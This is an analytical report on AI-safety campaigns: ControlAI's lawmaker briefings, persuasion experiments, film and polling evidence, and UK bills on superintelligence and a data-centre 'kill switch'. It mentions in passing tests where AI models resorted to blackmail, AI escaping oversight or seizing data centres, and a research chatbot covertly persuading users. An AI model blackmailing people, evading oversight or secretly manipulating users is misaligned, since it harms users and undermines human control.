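| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | about 12 months | unknown | Pledged to vote with the climate in mind |
| Results UK (1986) | over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined parliamentary groups on overseas aid and development |
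| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a parliamentary motion |

By this count, ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, or 31 per adviser. Only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask recruited them about as fast or faster. The two authors conclude that further funding for ControlAI is probably among the most cost-effective options for people who fear extinction from AI.

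ControlAI's rates look less impressive when only MPs are counted. Its total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, while Zero Hour's includes only MPs and peers, and the People's Pledge counted only MPs. ControlAI had signed up about 46 MPs in 16 months, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour's 192 MPs in five and a half years also come to about 35 a year, while the People's Pledge signed up 87 a year and the Big Ask about 118. García Martínez dates ControlAI's first requests for signatures to September 2024, not December, which would lower its rates further.

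The figures per staff member are also uncertain. Zero Hour gained about 45 MPs and peers a year. ControlAI was more efficient if two people did that work (about 22 each), but Zero Hour was more efficient if one person did it. The analysis also describes the People's Pledge as far better resourced than ControlAI, although its own table lists four to six Pledge staff in total. The Pledge did have a wealthy chairman, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The analysis doesn't report what any campaign spent, so it can't support a conclusion about cost-effectiveness.

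The signatures are also hard to compare. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a formal way for MPs to record an opinion with almost no effort or political risk. Joining a group that supports environmental principles isn't much harder. Zero Hour asked lawmakers to back a particular bill, which arguably commits them to more than ControlAI's statement does. Greenpeace collected its pledges from voters. A campaign that got 50 MPs to defy their party in a vote would have achieved more than one that got 400 to sign a motion.

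Most of the other campaigns had an easier start than ControlAI because Parliament already took their subjects seriously. Climate change had been in the news for years by 2005, and 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. In 2024, hardly any lawmaker had spoken publicly about AI causing extinction. The comparison also uses well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so their results are hard to match.

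They exaggerate when they say that ControlAI began with none of the advantages the others had. Famous scientists and chief executives signed the 2023 statement, and ControlAI's own polling found broad public support for regulation. It also had rich supporters. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among ControlAI's backers.

Campaigns and networks with many supporters have had very different results. Around 200,000 people wrote letters supporting the Big Ask's motion, and a coalition of more than 100 organisations backed it. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. The Conservative Environment Network, by contrast, shrank from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI is somewhat protected from such a sudden loss because its signatories come from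 many parties, but a general election could still remove many of the MPs it has briefed.

### The companies' access to ministers

ControlAI has mostly briefed lawmakers outside the government, while AI companies meet with ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters in official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The science and technology department held 314 of them, about five a week. In that department's AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with a minister, and none at that department.

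Comparing those 530 meetings with ControlAI's 160 briefings would be misleading, as the authors point out. Ministers have to publish their meetings and ordinary MPs don't, so nobody knows how often companies brief MPs. Several lawmakers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI. Ministers also meet companies about routine matters, such as a new data centre, and these meetings need not involve any argument against regulation.

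Still, the imbalance matters because ministers largely decide which bills Parliament has time to pass. A hundred sympathetic lawmakers can embarrass a minister or amend a bill, but they seldom pass a law that the government opposes. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office and given it a full draft bill. Miotti and colleagues say they will now try harder to reach the British government directly.

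### Canada, Germany and the United States

The best evidence so far that the method works outside Britain comes from Canada. ControlAI's only staff member there, who had never worked in policy, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Miotti and colleagues say this person held more meetings with representatives in one month than any other lobbyist or advocate in the country. Parliamentary committees then held hearings on the risks of AI, with witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

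Canadian lawmakers have also signed a stronger statement, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada, which asks the country to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI reports more than 30 Canadian supporters, but its list has 13 names, one of whom signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. If those MPs make up the difference, much of the total came from one party's decision rather than from persuading lawmakers one by one. Either way, the signatures suggest that a direct request for a ban doesn't deter every politician.

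The work in Germany is at an earlier stage and also has one member of staff. The German campaign reuses the Canadian text, and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany kept an English line with the words "Canada should negotiate".

The American figures are for meetings, not supporters. By spring 2026, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and briefed more than 90 congressional offices with little more than one staff member. Miotti and colleagues say this took five months, while lgonza and a co-author say about nine. AI safety advocates had gotten into congressional offices before. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes how Orpheus had 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June 2023. Competition for attention is also much greater in Washington. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024.

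ControlAI wants to match its British work in every other G7 country and to hire about 18 people to brief Congress. Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give them roughly a 10% chance of securing an international ban, and $500 million about 30%. The British and Canadian results give them some basis for predicting how many lawmakers the new staff could meet, but much less for estimating the odds of a ban, since signatures have not yet led to a law against superintelligence in any country.

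## Testing whether attitudes changed

Campaigns have to ask people what they think, because most members of the public don't record a change of mind the way a lawmaker can by signing a statement, and viewer-minutes only measure how long a video was playing. How much campaigns learn depends mainly on whether they also ask people who never saw the message.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

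Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, used the simplest method in a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wilson asked 100 people in the United States to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI and then say how it had affected them. The reading took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

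Wilson concludes that such views are "highly tractable" (easy to change). But nobody asked the readers what they thought beforehand, so 79% is the share who said they had changed. Someone who has just read a warning about AI can easily guess which answer the questioner hopes for, and 20 of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson also reports a "moderate impact" on concern, but bases this on Cohen's f, which measures how much the effects of the four texts differed. Those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

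People are also often bad at judging what has influenced them. In *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals' attitudes*, Howell (2014) asked filmgoers what they had done as a result of seeing a climate film, and found reason to doubt their explanations. Self-reports can help a campaign drop a text that readers find silly, but they can't show that anyone's opinion changed.

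### Asking before and after: the Harvard talk

A campaign can avoid relying on people's memories by asking the same question before and after an event. Kestin and Soares did this at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after responses of 89 people.

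The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

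The mean and the median are both correct. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, here the 45th of 89. It was 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% afterwards. Kestin and Soares recorded each range as its midpoint, so the median could only be 50% or 70% here. The mean averages all 89 midpoints, so the 54 people who didn't change their answers limited how much it rose.

An invented example shows the same effect. Suppose five people answer 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 97.5%, so the median is 50% and the mean is 52%. If the third person moves up one range to 70% and nobody else changes, the median rises to 70% but the mean rises only to 56%.

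The paper's abstract reports the medians but not the means. A campaign that did the same would imply that the typical listener moved by 20 points, when most didn't move at all. The mean rose by about six points, which is a fairer summary.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
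| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people's estimates had no clear link with how much they knew. Afterwards, people who knew less tended to give higher estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but only two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance, and the newcomers' result depends on only nine people. The organisers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have felt that they had known very little before.

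The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the biggest gains among newcomers. Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk. The talk very probably caused the change in answers, since few people revise their estimate of human extinction within an hour for no reason, and almost five times as many people raised their estimate as lowered it. It's harder to know what the new answers mean, because people who have just heard a speaker argue a case may feel pressure to agree when they see the same question again, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Answering anonymously reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

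The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, so these results can't predict how an ordinary audience would react. About half the attendees didn't complete both surveys, and they may have liked the talk less than those who did. Nobody surveyed the audience again a week or a month later.

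The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, and Soares leads MIRI, which wants people to raise their estimates. They did report the result for experts, which doesn't help MIRI's case. A study by an independent team would still be more convincing.

### Letting chance decide who sees the message

An experiment can provide the missing control group by randomly assigning people to different messages. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in every other way, so a clear difference between them afterwards probably comes from the message.

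Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind for a different purpose. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested whether describing AI in human terms, as in "the model thinks", changes what people believe about it. The researchers randomly gave participants in the United States one of five reading packets and analysed 815 responses. Four packets neutrally explained either language models or the systems that recommend products and videos, in either human or more mechanical terms. The choice of terms made little or no difference.

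The fifth packet, "Doomsday", served as a check on whether one reading session could change views at all. It had seven or eight pages of excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The 97 people who read it became more negative about AI's effect on society, with their average rating falling from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

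Hou and colleagues report very strong evidence that both drops are real, but the drops were small, at 0.40 and 0.32 points on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Both are below the half point they had set as their benchmark for a small but meaningful effect.

The researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, but the published averages also allow a comparison with the neutral groups. Readers of the neutral packets became slightly more positive on both questions, by about 0.10 and 0.18 points. Relative to them, the Doomsday readers' average answers fell by about half a point on each question.

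The comparison with the neutral groups matters even more for the questions about losing control of AI. Agreement that people might lose control fell by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers. Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time, including whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off, and these seem to have been harder to agree with. In the neutral groups, agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. The Doomsday packet therefore probably left people more worried than they would otherwise have been, although in a before-and-after survey alone it would have appeared to reassure them. The comparison is a bit rough because the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, and many more failed it in some groups than in others.

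None of these questions shows whether readers would act. Two climate experiments suggest that beliefs change more easily than behaviour. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics read an article about either climate change or another subject. The climate articles raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations, but an index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and a donation rose by only 0.07. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, telling people what scientists agree on briefly changed their beliefs but made them no more likely to support new policies or give real money.

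### Why experiments overstate what a campaign achieves

Hou and colleagues paid each reader $16.50 and tested them on what they had read. Researchers call this forced exposure because participants have to attend to the message, whereas people can stop watching a campaign's video.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this can make. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks:

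- One group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- Another group had an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- A third group also had an ordinary chatbot, but at the end each person had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

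The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of hidden persuasion. If opinions follow a bell curve, the larger shift moves someone from the middle to a position beyond about 64% of people, and the smaller one to a position beyond about 51%. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation changed support by 21 percentage points, while the hidden persuasion changed it by one point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

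Part of the explanation is that many people never received the hidden message. 40% of the group never encountered an argument about basic income, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and later added economic news and suggested questions to bring the subject up. The message also had little effect when people did receive it. Velez and colleagues estimate that it shifted the attitudes of people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot typically said 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

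Campaigners don't need to divide every experimental result by ten. A film about extinction is open about its purpose, so it has more in common with the open conversation. But films also have to reach people. If a film shifted its viewers' attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and one adult in 20 watched it, the average shift across all adults would be 0.018. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who choose such a film are often already worried.

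Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that also supports AI safety work, funded the chatbot study. The small effect is more believable because the researchers tried hard to produce a large one, for example by choosing an issue on which few Americans have firm views.

### How long the effects last

Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on the same platform, paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the shift was 0.101 standard deviations, about 60% of the original effect.

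Studies of climate messages disagree about whether effects last. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports tests of three sets of advertisements, with surveys 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after each campaign began. Two of the three sets still had effects at the last survey. People in one treatment group were 2.25 times as likely as the comparison group to hold accurate beliefs about the speed of climate change. The paper describes these tests as quasi-experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Later surveys may also reflect recent exposure if the advertisements kept running.

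The political scientist Ethan Porter, by contrast, calls the gains from reading about climate science "fleeting". GW Today's *Study* quotes him on an experiment in which articles that cast doubt on the science almost eliminated the effect of earlier, accurate ones. The effect of a campaign about AI is likely to shrink in a similar way, since its audience will also hear from people who think the danger is exaggerated.

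Howell followed one audience for much longer. In March 2009 she surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after *The Age of Stupid*, in which a survivor in 2055 looks back from a world ruined by climate change. Immediately afterwards, viewers were more concerned, more motivated to act and more confident that they could do something useful. When she surveyed them again in June 2010, 15 months later, she could no longer measure any of these gains. Viewers also hadn't always acted on their intentions.

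Only 104 of the original 241 completed the last survey. Howell also had no comparison group, and a heavily reported United Nations climate conference took place in the meantime, so her results can't show whether the film's effect faded or the national mood changed. The filmmakers had hoped to create 250 million activists, but her results don't support the idea that one frightening film makes lasting activists.

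### What two famous films did

More than 80 million Americans watched the nuclear war film *The Day After* on ABC in November 1983. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of the public before and after the broadcast on the same evening. The film did not transform views of nuclear weapons or nuclear war. Messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups also showed no sign of a new movement. Support unexpectedly rose for President Reagan, who was in the middle of an arms build-up.

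Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people rated their chances of surviving one lower. They felt less able to do anything to prevent a war, yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activity. The two studies are consistent if the film made people care more about nuclear war without changing what they wanted the government to do. Crossen and colleagues' findings suggest that these intentions didn't lead to much action.

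Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the huge publicity around the film. If they are right, comparing viewers with non-viewers would underestimate the film's effect, because the publicity reached both groups. But other events could also have affected both groups, such as the Soviet Union walking out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

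Opinion surveys also miss a film's effect on a single powerful viewer. Mental Floss's *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* reports that President Reagan saw the film before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He took it as a reason both to prevent nuclear war and to keep a strong deterrent.

Research on Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) gives better evidence about behaviour. *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (Nolan, 2010) found all three effects among moviegoers and students. But a follow-up a month later found little change in what people did, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on*.

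In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) used purchase records rather than a survey to test whether the film *An Inconvenient Truth* changed behaviour. He combined records of 12,902 carbon offsets (payments that fund projects to reduce emissions) from the nonprofit seller Carbonfund with a list of the 1,389 US zip codes where cinemas had shown the film. In the two months after its release, purchases within ten miles of a screening rose by 50% relative to purchases further away. The two sets of places followed similar patterns in other months, so the film is the most likely cause.

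The effect was small in absolute terms. Even the nearer zip codes each averaged only about 0.15 purchases a month, so the 50% rise probably amounted to a few hundred extra purchases at most, though the film took more than $20 million at the American box office. Jacobsen found little evidence that people bought again a year later, when their annual offsets had run out. Viewers may have done other things that these records didn't capture, such as driving less.

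### Following the same question for years

National polls can show whether public opinion is changing if pollsters keep both the question and the population the same. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk has been put to several different groups. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with it in Rethink Priorities' survey, and 70% of voters agreed in a July poll for the AI Policy Institute. Kestin and Soares cite that poll along with a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. In Soares's audience, 93% agreed before he spoke. These figures differ mostly because they describe different groups, not because opinion changed.

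Pew Research Center has a more useful series, because it has repeatedly asked whether Americans are more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were more concerned has changed as follows:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT spread during those months, but the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety also published their well-known warnings then, so the timing fits more than one explanation. The figure barely changed in 2025 and 2026, when campaigns grew much larger.

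The flat line in Pew's polling doesn't show that the later campaigns failed. Concern might have fallen without them as people got used to chatbots. Pew's question is also very broad, so someone who stopped worrying about jobs and started worrying about extinction would give the same answer as before. Measuring a campaign's effect requires an estimate of how concerned people would have been without it, and a national poll alone doesn't provide one.

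Earlier films show that opinion trends can be misleading evidence of a film's effect. Skeptical Science reports that American belief in human-caused warming rose from 41% to 50% after *An Inconvenient Truth*, but asks how anyone can know whether the film contributed. In a master's thesis, Powell notes that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already declining when *The Day After* came out, so someone who saw only that trend might conclude that the film had reassured people.

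### What an adequate test would look like

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used several methods that a campaign could copy. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which stopped them from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. Their comparison group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject, so both groups had a conversation. In one experiment, they also counted real donations to Save the Children instead of asking people whether they would give.

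A test of a campaign video could work like this:

1. Invite people to a series of surveys about current affairs without mentioning AI. Ask about AI along with other issues, so that participants are less likely to guess the purpose.
2. Randomly assign each person to a page that includes either the campaign's video or an unrelated one of the same length. Let people skip it, and count everyone in their assigned group whether they watched or not.
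3. Ask the same questions a day, a month and six months later, including one about AI's salience.
4. Offer everyone the chance to email their representative, through links that show which group each email came from.
5. Have people outside the campaign analyse the results, and agree beforehand to publish them whatever they show.

The participants could come from a commercial opt-in panel. Such panels are unreliable for measuring national opinion, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the difference between them would show how the video affected people like those on the panel.

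The test would need many people, because realistic effects are small. By the usual standards, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people in each group at the final survey. If people dropped out at the same rate as in Howell's study, the campaign would have to start with about 3,700 in each group. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers would reduce that number. Wilson paid about $1.57 per panel member, and at that rate one short survey of 7,400 people would cost roughly $11,600. Several surveys and a long video would cost more, but probably still less than the $160,000 that 80,000 Hours spent on its *AI 2027* video.

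Groups of 3,700 would also be large enough to show whether the video had raised the share of people who emailed a representative from 1% to 2%. Since concern rarely leads to action, a campaign would learn more from that result than from another rise in concern.

Testing individuals would miss a campaign's effect on people who hear about it from friends or the news, as many Americans did with *The Day After*. Organisers of a large advertising campaign could instead randomly choose which local television markets get the advertisements first. They could then survey people in both sets of markets and count the letters that representatives receive from each. The Future of Life Institute began its 2026 advertisements in five states, which are too few for this comparison, but the United States has about 210 television markets.

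## Judging whether a campaign changed policy

A campaign can test a video by showing it to a random half of a large group, but it can't test its influence on a government this way. Britain, for example, has only one prime minister at a time, and many other people try to influence the same decisions. Anyone judging whether a campaign changed policy has to work more like a historian, finding out who asked for what and when, and considering whether the same thing would have happened anyway.

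### A ladder of results

Campaigns tend to list meetings, speeches and laws together as achievements. It helps to rank them by how close each one comes to changing what an AI company does:

1. Meeting: a lawmaker or official hears the campaign's case.
2. Signature: the lawmaker supports a statement in public.
3. Debate: the legislature discusses the demand and a minister has to answer.
4. Bill: somebody turns the demand into legal text, either as a new bill or as an amendment to an existing one.
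5. Government position: ministers say what they will do.
6. Law: the text takes effect.
7. Enforcement: a regulator or court makes a company do something it would not otherwise have done.

Events don't always follow this order. A government can change its position out of fear, without any debate, and a company may change its behaviour because it expects a law.

It is usually easiest to show that a campaign caused the early, least important results, because the campaign does most of that work itself. By the time a bill becomes law, ministers, civil servants, companies and other campaigns have all influenced it, so the campaign's own effect is harder to prove.

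### How to decide who deserves credit

To judge a particular result:

1. Write down exactly what the campaign asked for, and the date.
2. Check the order of events. A campaign can't take credit for a decision the government had already made. Asking first proves little, though, because campaigns are always asking for something.
3. Look for people who credit the campaign, and consider what it costs them to do so. A backbencher can thank a campaign group for free. A prime minister would rather appear to follow experts than lobbyists, so a lack of thanks is only weak evidence that the group had no influence.
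4. Look for fingerprints, meaning details that probably came from the campaign. If a group asks for a rule that companies report accidents within 36 hours, a law that says 36 hours is much better evidence than one that says "promptly".
5. List the other possible causes and work out what each would lead you to expect.

A campaign can help change a policy without being the only cause. For example, an accident may make a minister want to act, while a campaign supplies the text of the law. It then helps to ask how much of the result would have been missing without the campaign.

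ControlAI's work in Britain in 2026 is a good test case because ControlAI published its requests and Parliament keeps a full record of who said what.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

The government already had a standard answer on superintelligence by December 2025, when Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about it but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

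ControlAI's part in the two January debates is well documented because peers acknowledged it in their speeches. In the first debate, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). He asked the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. All three requests match ControlAI's aims. Baroness Ritchie credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that nobody had a technical solution in sight. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI in the debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

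It is less clear that the first debate depended on ControlAI. Fairfax said that AI had interested him all his life and that he had last spoken about it two years earlier, before ControlAI began its briefings. His question also quoted a warning from the head of MI5, which would have given him a reason to ask it anyway. Without ControlAI, he might well have secured a debate on whether AI was controllable, but he would probably have said less about prohibition.

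Many speakers used the same material, such as the Center for AI Safety's statement and warnings by company leaders. Baroness Cass dropped some of her quotations because the House had already heard them. The overlap could come from a shared briefing, but the quotations are famous enough that several peers could have found them independently.

The debates did not change the government's answer. Lord Leong replied to Fairfax that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and said he personally thought a single AI bill would be very difficult. Baroness Lloyd gave Hunt much the same reply and did not take up the moratorium. When Baroness Berger asked about superintelligence the following week, Leong began by saying there was "considerable debate" about it, a phrase ministers had also used in December and on 8 January (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026).

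A debate also gives opponents a chance to speak. Ten peers spoke about the moratorium before the minister replied, and only about half supported it or something similar. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, thought nobody could enforce it. Lord Markham worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would ignore it. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump's administration would probably obstruct it.

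### The "kill switch" amendment

ControlAI next tried to add a clause to a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy and water. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the clause, New Clause 12 (NC12), and ControlAI writes in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on it. ControlAI was already listing NC12 among its results in March 2026.

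The clause would let ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency (full text in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. They would then have seven days to report to Parliament, and the data centre's owner could go to the High Court. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills.

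The clause requires ministers to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. One listed cause is AI that can escape human oversight, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI says the clause defines superintelligence and could be the first law anywhere to do so, but the clause mentions superintelligence without really defining it.

The eleven MPs who co-sponsored NC12 were Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members and one independent. Sobel argued for it on 2 June in a debate on national emergencies, saying that Britain could not "pull the plug" if an AI system took over its data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*). Two weeks later the Commons considered the clause with more than a dozen others (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

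The Commons evidently didn't add the clause to the bill, because Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called them a "vital safety net". He had praised ControlAI's campaign in the January debate, but he had also co-chaired Parliament's group on AI for nine years. ControlAI can fairly claim that it helped put the idea into legal text, but not that the government accepted it.

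In November a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced the government to take some services offline. Within about a week, ministers promised their own amendment to the same bill, which would commit them to review whether its rules should cover government services. This is much closer to the Liberal Democrats' June proposal to bring local councils under the rules than to NC12. The attack gave ministers a reason to change the bill, and ControlAI's clause was ready, but their announcement didn't include it.

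### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill's text supports this, since the definition Pinsent Masons quotes from it matches the one in ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, almost word for word.

The draft defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. An AI system counts if it could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The main provisions are:

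- Anyone who tries to develop such a system, or recklessly risks developing one, commits a crime. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could pay £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
- The government must monitor the supply of computing power. Large providers would have to keep a register of their customers and what they use it for.
- Developers must take precautions against improving certain skills in their systems, such as hacking or acquiring money without human direction.
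- Automating AI research is a crime in itself, with the same penalties as developing superintelligence.
- The government must work towards an international ban.

The rule on automated research would affect systems that exist now. It covers AI that chooses the aims or methods of AI research when no person has approved them at each important stage. Google DeepMind is based in London, and leading companies already use AI to help build their next models, so some of that work might become illegal. A government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain would have a strong reason to refuse the bill even if it shared ControlAI's fears.

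On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Three days later, more than 70 lawmakers asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan reports that the lawmakers included 15 former ministers and wanted "a coalition of the willing". The government again declined to support the bill.

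*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in the autumn Narayan, by then the AI minister and a member of the Cabinet, claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on other people's work without permission risks being sued by the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

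The minister's answer is weak evidence that the campaign had an effect, because ministers rarely explain why they aren't banning something unless people keep asking for a ban. But by then journalists were also asking about superintelligence, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November. That debate apparently did not take place, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. Backbenchers' bills often stall without a vote, because a shout of "Object" can postpone one to another Friday. *Friday 4th July 2025* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) shows three bills in a row being postponed this way. An objection may also have postponed Sobel's bill, or MPs may have run out of time.

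Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who led the November debate, had co-sponsored NC12. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced a similar debate for 26 October, which Lake presumably had to postpone or hold outside the main chamber. Lake cited hacking by AI agents and the Anthropic resignation, and wanted the government to restrict superintelligence, pass binding rules and use the G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. These requests are close to ControlAI's, but Davies doesn't mention ControlAI.

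### What the government adopted

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries must agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
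- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The table compares these commitments with what ControlAI and the lawmakers working with it had asked for.

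| Request | Government's position on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recognise that superintelligence could cause human extinction | Warned that AI might soon improve itself beyond human control, but did not mention extinction |
| Ban the development of superintelligence in Britain | Refused |
| Pass binding rules for the most powerful AI | Asked companies to be transparent and offered to help evaluate their models |
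| Take emergency powers to shut down data centres | Announced no such powers |
| Use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement | Adopted |
| Make that agreement a prohibition | Proposed the four guardrails instead |

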